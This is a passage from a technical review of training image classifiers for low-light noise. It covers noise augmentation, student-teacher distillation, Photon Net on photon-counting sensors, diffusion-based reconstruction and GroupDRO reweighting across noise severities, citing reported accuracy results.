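When the exact camera noise in dim scenes is unknown, Gaussian noise is a reasonable substitute. It is less likely to help with row stripes or coloured blotches, where neighbouring pixels share errors.

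### Training on the test corruption

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are meant only for testing, so Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets when the training included one of them. In the table above, they bracket the scores for both Gaussian versions. They also bracket the score for adversarial noise, because this learned noise is so similar to the benchmark's.

AugMix, which combines chains of simple image edits, leaves out operations that overlap with the benchmark. Its 41% accuracy on shot noise therefore better reflects performance on unfamiliar corruption than the 65% from training with Gaussian noise at five levels. Speckle noise is a less clear case. The benchmark's rule allows training on it because it is a spare corruption, outside the 15 in the main test. But like shot noise, it is stronger in bright areas, and training on it raised accuracy on shot noise to 58%.

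Someone who builds a classifier for a known camera has no reason to follow the rule, because the noise is predictable and the classifier should train on it. The resulting accuracy measures only how well the classifier handles noise it was trained on. The same limit applies to results for SharpDRO and its competitors, which train and test on the same type of corruption.

### The cost on clean images

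Drawing six severities evenly leaves only a sixth of the images clean, which could reduce accuracy in good light. The five-level version of Rusak and colleagues avoids this by keeping half the images clean and giving each noise level about a tenth. Its clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They varied the share of noisy training images from 0 to 100% and repeated each setting ten times. Making 5 to 10% of the images noisy gave most of the benefit. When a fifth of the pixels in each test image were black or white, accuracy was about 25% after training on clean images alone and about 91% when 10 to 20% of the training images had the same noise. Accuracy on clean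 images fell from about 92% to 91%. Training with strong Gaussian noise reduced it more, and the drop grew with the share of noisy images.

These experiments did not include shot noise, and each network was tested on the noise it had trained on. They also do not show that a very small share is enough. Five per cent of the 45,000 training images is 2,250, about 12 times the 183 images at severity 5 under the Poisson severity model.

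### Even sampling or reweighting

Reweighting, which a later section covers, can give every severity the same total influence without making new images. Under the Poisson severity model, the loss of each severity 5 image would have to be multiplied by about 45. But the network would still learn from the same 183 photographs at that severity, and a large network can memorise them. Even sampling provides the same balance with thousands of different photographs.

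None of the three classifier studies above compares augmentation with reweighting, but a related comparison exists for denoisers. In *One Size Fits All*, Gnansambandam and Chan (2020) asked how to divide training samples among noise levels when one network has to remove them all. As benchmarks, they trained a specialist network for each tenth of the noise range, which ran from σ = 0 to 100 on the 256-level scale. Their method trains the single network on the current mix of noise levels, measures how far it falls short of each specialist, and then increases the share of the levels with the largest shortfall.

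With noise levels sampled evenly, the denoiser matched the specialist on the strongest noise but had about 20% more squared error on the weakest. To even out this gap across noise levels, the program drew 81.3% of the samples from the weakest tenth of the range and only 0.8% from the strongest tenth. The denoiser's squared error was then 3 to 5% higher than the specialist's at every level.

The worst-case method moved samples away from severe noise because it compared the result at each noise level with the best achievable at that level. A method based only on raw loss would favour severe noise, where even the best network has a high loss. Severe noise made up only 0.8% of the samples, but each pass used 384,000 image patches, so about 3,000 of them had severe noise, newly generated every time. A classifier may need a different mix, but the example shows that a low proportion of severe images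 does less harm when the supply of different ones is unlimited.

### When simulation is impossible

Noise augmentation can start from moderately noisy photographs, as long as they are cleaner than the images it is meant to produce. If an image already has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18, adding noise with σ = 0.33 brings the total to 0.38, because the variances add. Thinning likewise turns a RAW image with shot noise into a noisier one, for example by reducing ten electrons per pixel to one. Both calculations require knowing the noise already present.

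Adding noise fails if every available image is already as noisy as the worst case, as can happen in microscopy. It also fails if nobody can model the corruption, or if the rare images differ in content as well as noise. Night photographs, for example, contain headlights and lit windows, which added noise cannot create. In these cases, the remaining options are to collect more real examples or make better use of the few that exist. If clean originals exist, developers can go beyond augmentation and train the network to respond similarly to the clean and noisy copies, as a later section describes.

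### Large pretrained models

Recent vision models learn from far larger and more varied image collections than ImageNet. These collections might include enough noisy pictures to make training with added noise unnecessary. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a model that learns general image features without labels. With its weights frozen and a simple linear classifier on top, it was the most robust overall of the models compared on ImageNet-C, but that result does not show how it did on shot noise.

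According to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain such corruptions. They are less robust to some others, including shot noise and other kinds of noise.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured the effect of image corruptions, each at three strengths, on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires looking at the picture. The strongest shot noise lowered accuracy by 12.9 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3, from 85.3% to about 72%, and by an average of 5.1 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, from about 90% to 85%.

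Models can answer some questions correctly by guessing without the picture. Gemma 3 scored about 41% with the picture removed, so the picture added 44 points, and noise removed 29% of that gain. The Qwen models lost about 11% of their gain. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for ResNet-50, because Saxena and colleagues set their own noise strengths and the task is different. The models are also fairly small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they don't represent the strongest current systems.

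Nine models lost an average of only 1.6 points when the pictures were darkened without added noise, even at the highest strength. Shot noise was therefore considerably more harmful than darkness, but it was not the worst corruption. Some models lost more than 30 points when the pictures were enlarged in a way that distorts their detail.

Accuracy alone can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 19 corruptions, using questions selected because corruption changed the models' predictions. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because wrong answers happened to become right, but the probabilities the models assigned to the options became less reliable.

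## Denoising, joint training and guidance from clean images

Noise augmentation trains a network on a noisy copy of a photograph and its label, but makes no further use of the clean original, which contains far more information than the label. Researchers have used clean originals to train denoisers, since the original shows what each noisy pixel should look like. They have also used a network trained on bright pictures to extract features from the original, which are numbers that describe edges, textures and parts of objects, and used these to guide the classifier's own features.

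### Four designs and their losses

Let x be a clean image, z its noisy version and y its category. D is a denoiser, a network that turns one image into another, and C is a classifier. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The table shows which parts are trained on noisy images and the loss they minimise. The constants a, b and λ set the relative weights of the loss terms.

| Design | Trained on noisy images | Loss |
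|---|---|---|
| Denoise, then classify | denoiser | ‖D(z) − x‖² |
| Restoration for a fixed classifier | denoiser | ‖D(z) − x‖² + a · feature difference + b · CE(C(D(z)), y) |
| Joint training | denoiser and classifier | CE(C(D(z)), y) |
| Student-teacher training | classifier (the "student") | CE(C(z), y) + λ · feature difference |

In the first design, the denoiser learns to reproduce the clean pixels, and a classifier trained on clean images labels the result. This can blur details the classifier needs, because the denoiser that minimises squared error outputs the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Suppose a noisy picture of a bird fits two clean pictures equally well, and they differ only in whether a thin white wing bar lies in one row of pixels or the next. The average has a bar twice as wide with half the contrast.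 A classifier that has seen only sharp wing bars may miss the blurred one, although both clean pictures show a sharp bar.

Training a denoiser for a fixed classifier adds two terms to the denoiser's loss. One is the difference between the features that a trained network extracts from the denoised and clean images, and the other is the classifier's error. The gradient of that error with respect to each denoised pixel is used to update the denoiser, while the classifier stays unchanged. This encourages the denoiser to preserve details that help classification, such as a bird's wing bar. Its output must still look clean, because the classifier was trained only on clean images.

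Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues removed this restriction in *Dirty Pixels* (2017) by training the denoiser and classifier together. They object that conventional cameras process images for human viewers, in a fixed sequence of separate steps. In joint training, the denoiser can output any image that helps the classifier. According to Gnanasambandam and Chan's summary, the paper found that gentle denoising is preferable because it preserves more of the features that classification needs. Some versions of joint training keep a squared-error term for the denoiser. With unlimited training data, cross-entropy alone would be hard to improve on, since it measures classification directly. The extra guidance in the other designs matters because data are limited.

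Student-teacher training, which Gnanasambandam and Chan introduced to low-light classification, needs no denoised picture. The teacher is a classifier already trained on clean images, and its weights stay fixed. The student receives the noisy version of each image and minimises

Σₙ { CE(C(zₙ), yₙ) + λ Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) ‖Tⱼ(xₙ) − Cⱼ(zₙ)‖² }

where Tⱼ and Cⱼ are the features of teacher and student at layer j, and Nⱼ is the number of features in that layer. After training, only the student remains in use.

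Squared error also makes the student average, but over the teacher's features instead of pixels. If the teacher has a feature that responds to a wing bar wherever it lies, both candidate pictures produce a strong response, so the average response is also strong. Averaging features can therefore preserve information that averaging pixels blurs.

Gnanasambandam and Chan first checked how noise affects the features of a network trained on clean images. As the light fell, the features moved further from those of the clean image and accuracy dropped. This correlation does not prove that bringing the features closer would raise accuracy, because lower light could worsen both independently. Comparing networks trained with and without the feature term is a better test.

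### The four designs on a photon-counting sensor

Gnanasambandam and Chan compared the designs on simulated images from a quanta image sensor (QIS) at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 photons per pixel. The simulation used the sensor model described earlier, with read noise of 0.25 electrons for the QIS and 2 electrons for a conventional sensor.

One dataset contained ten easily distinguished kinds of animal from ImageNet, with about 9,000 training, 1,000 validation and 3,000 test images. The other contained ten dog breeds, which look much more alike, with 1,148 training, 292 validation and 479 test images. Every method used the same classifier, VGG-16, so that differences in results would reflect the training. The full denoiser was a 20-layer network called a U-Net. For joint and student-teacher training, the researchers also tested a "shallow" version, in which two small layers replaced the U-Net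 and only had to convert the sensor's colour pattern into an ordinary colour image.

The table gives the main results for dogs.

| Photons per pixel | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Restoration for a fixed classifier / student-teacher | 35.6% / 52.1% |
| 1 | Joint training / student-teacher, both shallow | 53.9% / 62.7% |
| 4 | Conventional sensor / QIS, both student-teacher | 69.8% / 72.9% |

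Student-teacher training did better than the other methods at every light level. At 1 ppp, its shallow version led the shallow version of joint training by 8.8 percentage points, or about 42 of the 479 test images. A deep denoiser helped joint training considerably but made little difference to student-teacher training on QIS images, so the lead over the best joint network was probably smaller.

The fixed classifier did badly because the denoiser could not produce clean enough images at 0.25 ppp. Gnanasambandam and Chan conclude that the classifier itself must be retrained for low light.

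The paper gives two accuracies for student-teacher training with VGG-16 on dogs at 0.25 ppp, 52.1% in the text, as above, and 48.6% in a table comparing classifiers. It does not explain the difference. The higher figure may belong to the version with a deep denoiser, the natural counterpart to the restoration method, and the lower one to the shallow version, but the paper describes the deep denoiser's effect as quite small. Separate training runs could also explain the gap, which amounts to about 17 test images. With either figure, student-teacher training is at least 13 points ahead of restoration for a fixed classifier.

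The same table shows that student-teacher training also helps networks other than VGG-16. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy images, it raised accuracy from 42.1% to 48.6% for VGG-16, from 43.3% to 49.1% for ResNet and from 44.3% to 50.0% for Inception. Changing the training method mattered more than changing the network, since the three networks differed by at most about two points under the same training.

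The QIS's advantage over the conventional sensor grew as the light dimmed, from 3.1 points at 4 ppp to 23.1 points at 0.25 ppp. This is consistent with the formula for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which gives 2.0 for the QIS and 1.4 for the conventional sensor at four electrons, and 0.45 and 0.12 at a quarter of an electron. The simulated conventional sensor also lacks a black level, which may exaggerate its disadvantage.

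### Why the teacher helps

The training curves suggest that the teacher reduces overfitting. Under joint training, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss fell at first and then rose, because the network was learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Student-teacher training had a higher training loss but a much lower validation loss.

This is plausible with only about 115 training images per breed. A label picks one of ten breeds, whereas the teacher provides thousands of target values for each image, and the student cannot match them all by memorising the breed of each noisy image. If overfitting is the main problem, the teacher's advantage should shrink as the training set grows. Testing this would require varying the number of images while holding the categories and light level fixed.

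Gnanasambandam and Chan also tested the method with real cameras. They displayed animal pictures on a computer screen and photographed them from a metre away with a prototype QIS and a commercial conventional camera. They adjusted the apertures and the screen's brightness so that both sensors received the same average number of photons per pixel. Exposures lasted 75 microseconds for the QIS and 250 for the conventional camera. The researchers had trained the networks only on simulated images, whose simulation matched the cameras' noise settings and included random differences in sensitivity between pixels.

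Student-teacher training again did better than joint training, and the QIS did better than the conventional camera. But the test had only 30 images at each of the five light levels, so a single image changed the accuracy at one level by 3.3 percentage points. The results are therefore better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the differences between them.

### Photon Net

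Goyal and Gupta noted that in extremely low light, a clean-image teacher's features can be a very distant target. A single binary frame at 0.11 ppp is mostly black with scattered white dots, and it may have no visible structure in common with the clean photograph. Their method, Photon Net, adds images of the same scene at intermediate light levels.

They make each picture by adding up N simulated binary frames. If the dimmest version has K frames, the brightest has L and there are n versions, then

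Nᵢ = K · (L/K)^(i/(n−1)), for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

rounded to whole numbers. With K = 1, L = 256 and n = 5, this gives 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 frames. Each step has four times the light of the previous one, which doubles the SNR. For a pixel that detects a photon in 11% of frames, the SNR rises from 0.35 with one frame to 0.7, 1.4, 2.8 and finally 5.6 with 256.

One network processes all five versions in the same training batch, with the same weights. Its loss is

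CE + λ · average of ‖φ(zᵢ) − φ(zⱼ)‖²

where φ(zᵢ) is the list of 512 features from the network's last layer before classification, and the average covers pairs of versions of the same scene. The feature penalty alone would be useless, since a network could reduce it to zero by giving every picture the same features. Cross-entropy prevents this, because the features also have to distinguish the categories.

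The intermediate levels help because a network can learn a series of small changes more easily than one large change. Neighbouring versions have similar amounts of noise, even though the individual dots fall in different places, so features that work with 256 frames need only modest adjustment to work with 64. The adjusted features are then a good starting point for 16. With shared weights, the network can immediately apply what it learns from bright pictures to dimmer ones.

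Unlike a fixed teacher in student-teacher training, Photon Net can also change its bright-image features. A fixed teacher may rely on fine feather detail that no network could recover from a single frame, and the student is still penalized for not reproducing it. Photon Net can instead shift towards features that can be detected at every light level, such as overall shape.

### Results for birds and cars

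Goyal and Gupta tested Photon Net on simulated pictures of 200 bird species and 196 types of car. All the classifiers used the ResNet-18 architecture and started from weights trained on clean images. "Joint" in the table is their version of *Dirty Pixels*, with a squared-error term for the denoiser.

| Photons per pixel | Birds: joint | Birds: student-teacher | Birds: Photon Net | Cars: joint | Cars: student-teacher | Cars: Photon Net |
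|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (1 frame) | 27.2% | 35.4% | 42.4% | 34.5% | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.22 (2 frames) | 31.3% | 39.5% | 48.6% | 43.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| 0.53 (5 frames) | 39.4% | 44.5% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| 1.07 (10 frames) | 44.2% | 48.1% | 58.7% | 65.8% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Photon Net reached nearly the same accuracy with one frame as joint training did with ten. On bird images, it needed two frames to match student-teacher training with ten, so better training had about the same effect as a fivefold increase in light.

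Random guessing would identify 0.5% of the birds correctly. *Robust Perception under Adverse Conditions* (Goyal, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, still describes inference below one photon per pixel as "an intractable problem" in its introduction. An accuracy of 42% from a single frame suggests that such inference is very difficult but not hopeless, at least when nothing moves.

Goyal and Gupta also trained several variants of the method on the bird images to find out which parts mattered. BM3D is a standard denoising algorithm that does not use a neural network.

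| Training method | 0.11 ppp | 1.07 ppp |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 21.4% | 43.0% |
| BM3D denoising, then classification | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| Several light levels, no feature penalty | 28.9% | 44.6% |
| Curriculum: clean images first, then noisier ones | 33.7% | 48.7% |
| Student-teacher training in steps, one light level at a time | 35.8% | 48.9% |
| Photon Net | 42.4% | 58.7% |

The third row is essentially noise augmentation at several strengths. Compared with training on noisy images alone, it raised accuracy by 7.6 points at 0.11 ppp but only 1.6 points at 1.07 ppp. Adding the feature penalty raised accuracy by a further 13.5 and 14.1 points, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from linking the versions of each scene, which ordinary augmentation does not do.

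Photon Net's improvement seems to depend on training all the light levels together and letting the features at every level change, not just on including intermediate levels. Stepwise student-teacher training passes through the same range of levels, but at 0.11 ppp it was only 0.4 points more accurate than training with a single clean-image teacher. Photon Net gained 6.9 points over the single teacher.

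Accuracy on single frames rose as Goyal and Gupta increased the number of levels from two, and plateaued at about five or six. A penalty weight of 25 worked best among those tested from 0 to 50. Networks deeper than ResNet-18 did better. The method also improved distance estimates from a single picture. At 0.11 ppp, its average relative error was 18.3%, compared with 20.9% for joint training.

### Photon Net on a real SPAD camera

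To test on real photon detections, Goyal and Gupta used a SwissSPAD2 camera to photograph a screen showing pictures of 122 of the bird species. The camera recorded binary frames of 512 by 256 pixels. They found its permanently bright "hot" pixels by photographing a black scene, then replaced those pixels using their neighbours. They used 3,656 pictures for training and 3,518 for testing, so these networks could learn from the real camera's output, unlike the QIS networks.

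| Photons per pixel | Joint training | Student-teacher | Photon Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.127 | 13.3% | 17.5% | 21.8% |
| 0.508 | 18.8% | 24.6% | 32.3% |
| 1.016 | 21.1% | 28.3% | 35.8% |
| 2.032 | 24.9% | 29.8% | 39.1% |

The ranking was the same as in the simulation, and it is much more certain than the ranking in the QIS test because there were thousands of test pictures. The accuracies were far lower than in the simulation, even though there were fewer species to choose from. Goyal and Gupta attribute this to the camera's lower resolution and lack of colour. A shortage of training pictures probably didn't cause it, since both experiments had about 30 per species. Some of the real images also had black patches, a fault of the camera.

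### Generative reconstruction

More recent denoisers build on image generators, which have learned from huge collections what pictures usually look like. Garg and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to restore SPAD frames. Their system, gQIR, compresses the noisy picture into a code, refines the code and expands it into a clean picture. A further stage combines the codes of successive frames to handle motion.

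The first stage uses much the same idea as student-teacher training. A fixed copy of the original encoder, the part that compresses pictures, computes the code of the clean image. The new encoder learns to produce a similar code from the noisy version by minimising

‖E_new(z) − E_fixed(x)‖²

along with losses on the finished picture. Without this term, the encoder learned to produce the same picture regardless of its input. That is the failure that cross-entropy prevents in Photon Net. After one pass through the training data, the version without the term scored 10.4 decibels on peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compared with 24.8 for the full method. PSNR measures how closely a picture matches the original, and a difference of 10 decibels means a tenfold difference in squared error.

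On single monochrome pictures, gQIR scored 27.3 decibels, while Restormer, a conventional denoiser that Garg and colleagues trained on the same kind of data, scored 28.7. But gQIR's pictures were sharper and did better on measures of visual quality. Restormer's output is closer to the average of the possible clean pictures, whereas gQIR produces one convincing candidate.

Neither score indicates how well a classifier would do. In the wing-bar example, a sharp candidate helps because both possibilities show the bar. But if the noisy frame fits two species equally well, the generated picture may show one of them so clearly that the classifier becomes overconfident. One safeguard is to generate many pictures from the same frame and check whether a classifier gives them all the same label.

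Garg and colleagues trained gQIR only at 3.5 ppp and warn that this limits its reliability at 1 ppp or less. Most of the light levels at which the student-teacher method and Photon Net were compared are therefore outside gQIR's intended range.

### Networks that read photon streams

Photon Net assumes that the scene is still while the camera collects its frames. Moving scenes require choosing how many frames to combine, and the choice must be quick because a one-megapixel sensor can produce more than 100 gigabits of data per second. *Streaming quanta sensors for online, high-performance imaging and vision* (2024) reports a compact running summary of the frames that reduces the data about a hundredfold. Reconstruction then takes 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation than with the best existing method, with comparable image quality.

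Sundar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quanta Neural Networks*, skip the reconstructed image altogether. They insert layers with a memory into an existing network. The first of these layers keeps a running average at each pixel,

Iₜ = aₜ · Iₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ) · Bₜ

where Bₜ is the new binary reading and aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the old average fades. With aₜ fixed at 0.99, random noise is as low as in an ordinary average of 199 frames, which take about two milliseconds at 100,000 frames per second. The layer adjusts aₜ to the amount of motion, so that moving areas stay sharp and still areas become less noisy. Later layers apply similar averaging to features.

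These networks need 50 to 200 times less computation, delay and data transfer than methods that reconstruct images first, but still roughly 10 to 100 times too much for a phone. The paper's examples include estimating distances and tracking points in scenes such as a person running at 1 lux.

*Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events* (2026), by Sundar, Thodima and colleagues, describes a way to average frames into a picture that goes directly to a standard vision network, with no retraining. For each pixel, the method keeps a probability for every possible length of time since the brightness last changed. If the pixel has probably been steady for a long time, the method averages over many frames. When an object crosses the pixel, the probabilities shift towards a recent change and the method averages over fewer frames.

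With this method, an unmodified network estimated the pose of a person running in about 0.05 lux. The camera detected fewer than 0.05 photons per pixel in each frame. This is not comparable with Photon Net's 0.11 photons per pixel, which was all the light its classifier received, because this method can combine 10,000 to 100,000 frames in still areas. At 0.05 photons per frame, that adds up to 500 to 5,000 photons per pixel. Moving areas are averaged much less and remain noisier, but the standard networks coped with the uneven noise.

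The method runs up to 10,000 times faster than the alignment method of *Quanta Burst Photography*. On simulated scenes, its estimates of distance and motion were clearly better than those from fixed exposures and competitive with those from reconstructed images. These tests do not measure classification accuracy. The recent experiments that do, such as those by Ma and colleagues and those in *Quantum Compressed Sensing Enables Image Classification with a Single Photon*, rely on changes to the lighting or optics, so they do not show which way of training on camera images works best.

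### Where the clean images come from

All four designs depend on clean originals or an accurate noise simulator, and usually on both. The denoisers need clean pictures as targets, and the teacher needs a clean version of every picture the student sees. Joint training with cross-entropy alone could use real noisy photographs with labels, but large labelled collections of these do not exist. Researchers therefore start with bright photographs and simulate the noise. If the simulation omits row stripes or uses the wrong amount of read noise, the network learns to correct for noise that differs from a real camera's.

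Real cameras can provide matching noisy and clean images when the scene is still. Yakovenko, Chakvetadze and colleagues (2025), in *AIM 2025 Low-light RAW Video Denoising Challenge*, mounted smartphones on a motorised rail and photographed arrangements of toys, books and artificial flowers in light of 1, 5 or 10 lux. They moved the phone a little between shots to imitate video. At the last position they took many more pictures and averaged them into a clean reference, with 200 pictures per reference for training data and 500 for test data. Averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of pictures, which is about 14-fold for 200 and 22-fold for 500, but it doesn't remove fixed-pattern noise.

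*ISP Distillation* (2021) takes a related approach, training a network to interpret RAW images, including short exposures, with guidance from a better signal. A SPAD camera can provide its own guidance, because summing 256 frames at 0.127 photons per pixel gives an image with about 33 photons per pixel.

A denoiser can even learn without any clean pictures if there are two noisy exposures, z₁ and z₂, of the same still scene. Let z₂ = x + e, where e is random noise that averages zero and is independent of the noise in z₁. Then, on average over the noise,

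‖D(z₁) − z₂‖² = ‖D(z₁) − x‖² + ‖e‖²

The last term does not depend on the denoiser, so training it to predict the second noisy picture has the same optimum as training it to predict the clean one. Yakovenko and colleagues used this technique, called Noise2Noise, for a simple baseline, which raised PSNR from 36.1 to 43.5 decibels. The winning entry, which combined several frames, reached 48.3.

The equation requires noise that averages zero, and clipping at black violates this condition. The equation also does not extend to a teacher's features, which are not a simple sum of pixel values. Noise can shift the features' average as well as scatter them, so a teacher shown only noisy pictures would give the student biased targets. Student-teacher training and Photon Net therefore still need a much brighter view of the same scene, which is unavailable for a fast-moving object or a living cell that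 strong light would damage.

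## Giving more weight to the worst noise levels

A training program can give existing rare images more weight even when nobody can simulate the noise or photograph the scene again in better light.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training (ERM) weights the average loss Lₛ at each severity level s by that level's share of the training images, which is only 0.37% for severity 5 in the Poisson severity model. A developer could replace these shares with fixed weights, such as one sixth for each of the six levels, but would have to choose them before knowing which levels are hardest to learn. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead derives the weights from the network's current losses:

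minimise over θ: max over q in Q of Σ qₛLₛ(θ)

For given network weights θ, the inner step picks, from the allowed set Q, the level weights q that maximize the total loss. Training then lowers this worst-case loss.

Some versions of DRO weight each image separately and allow any distribution within a set statistical distance of the training data. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that outliers can destabilise this kind of training. A mislabelled image, or one in which noise completely hides the object, keeps a high loss and therefore a high weight. Their method caps the weights and raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet by about one percentage point.

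GroupDRO weights whole groups instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied how it works in large neural networks and introduced a more stable algorithm for it. GroupDRO requires a group label for every training image but not for test images. With severity levels as the groups, Q contains every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the inner maximum is the loss of the worst level, and GroupDRO minimises

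maxₛ Lₛ(θ)

Suppose the loss is 2.3 at severity 5 and 0.1 at every other level. Reducing the severity 5 loss to 1.3 would lower the ERM objective by 0.0037 and the GroupDRO objective by 1.

GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss even if photon noise makes much of that loss unavoidable, which can reduce accuracy on cleaner images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a correction that subtracts a baseline from each group's loss. For severity levels, the baseline could be the loss of a specialist network, much as Gnansambandam and Chan used specialist denoisers. But with so few images at severity 5, the specialist's loss might be far from the best achievable.

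### The GroupDRO algorithm

Starting from equal level weights, the program repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean loss Lₛ at each severity level.
2. Multiply each level weight qₛ by exp(β·Lₛ), where β is a small constant.
3. Divide the level weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network slightly to reduce Σ qₛLₛ.

At each step, the ratio of two levels' weights changes by a factor of exp(β × difference in loss). With β = 0.01, if one level's loss stays 1 higher than the others', its weight grows relative to theirs by a factor of e^0.01, about 1.01, per step. After 100 steps that factor is e, about 2.7, and the level's share of the total weight has grown from 17% to 35%. After 500 steps its share reaches 97%. If its loss falls below another level's, weight gradually shifts to that other level.

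An earlier algorithm chose the worst group anew at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Gradual updates avoid these abrupt switches between groups and add less than 5% to the training time. They proved that the algorithm converges for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

Severity 5 is so rare that 69% of random batches of 100 images contain no examples of it. If the program records the missing loss as zero, that level's weight grows too slowly. With losses of 1.1 at severity 5 and 0.1 elsewhere, the weight would take about 420 steps to grow by a factor of e, instead of 100. Drawing from every group equally often avoids this problem, and the convergence proof assumes the program does so.

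### Why the weights may not matter

A large network can fit every training image, however noisy. The ERM and GroupDRO losses are then both almost zero, whatever the weights, even if the network has only memorised the severe images and misclassifies new ones. GroupDRO sets its weights from training losses, so the weights don't reflect these errors on new images. The weight on the severe images may even fall once the network has memorised them, although severity 5 still has the highest test error.

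Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the effect with a linear model and squared loss. Each training step changes the model's weights by

−η Σ qᵢ xᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where η is the step size, qᵢ the weight of image i and f(xᵢ) − yᵢ its current error. Every step thus adds multiples of the training images to the model's weights. After any number of steps, the total change has the form Σ cᵢxᵢ, with one unknown number cᵢ for each of the n images. Fitting all the images exactly gives n equations for these n unknowns. If no image is a weighted sum of the others, there is exactly one solution, and it does not depend on qᵢ. Reweighting changes the route to the solution but not the solution itself.

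Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Training with ERM, with fixed equal weights for the two digits, and with GroupDRO all produced the same model.

With cross-entropy, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and a linear model's weights grow without limit. Their direction still converges to the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training images, again regardless of qᵢ.

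Zhai and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks, but only to very wide, fully connected ones that train for a long time. For cross-entropy, the extension also requires a penalty on the weights. The image classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks of ordinary width, so the theory suggests how they tend to behave but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO beat ERM by 17 percentage points on the worst group even though both networks fitted the training images perfectly.

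### Stronger regularisation and early stopping

The level weights matter again if something prevents the network from fitting every training image, because they then influence which images it gets wrong. Weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large network weights, can prevent a perfect fit, and so can stopping training early.

Sagawa and colleagues tested both remedies on datasets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the correct answer. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither, and words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction.

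The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, for ERM and then GroupDRO.

| Dataset | Standard training | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | – | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The strong penalty was λ = 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, compared with a standard value of 0.0001. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI. With early stopping, the image networks trained for a single pass through the data.

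On the two image datasets, these restrictions made ERM worse on the rare group, so the differences in the last two columns exaggerate GroupDRO's advantage there. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best penalty and stopping time for each method, GroupDRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, while ERM reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%. Sampling equally from all groups reached 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%. So most of the gain on images came from weighting the groups equally, and adapting the weights added another 3 to 6 points. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

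Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n training images, because small groups tend to have a larger generalisation gap. With C = 2, this would add 0.17 to the loss at severity 5 but only 0.02 for clean images. Severity 5 would then keep a high weight even after its training loss had fallen to match the others. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, although average accuracy fell by three points.

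All of these settings need tuning, which is difficult when the worst group is tiny. A validation set with the training set's mix of severities would have about 37 images at severity 5. Accuracy measured on those images would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, too large to distinguish most settings. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by building a more balanced validation set. Someone who can simulate the noise could do the same, but could also generate additional training images with severe noise.

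Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic about these remedies. They prove that a penalty makes little difference unless it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably. They also cite real-application benchmarks where reweighting rarely improved on ERM, even with early stopping. Their alternatives include adding training data, for example through noise augmentation, and starting from a pretrained network. Changing the loss so that small groups end up further from the decision boundary can also help.

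*STaR-DRO* (2026), which concerns structured prediction rather than images, recommends delaying reweighting until at least the second pass through the data. Early losses can be high just because the network has hardly learned anything, and GroupDRO would treat them as a sign of a hard group. The paper also treats weight decay as essential to its method.

### Seeking stability across noise levels

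Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) also use group labels, but they train a network to behave consistently across groups instead of minimising the loss on the worst group.

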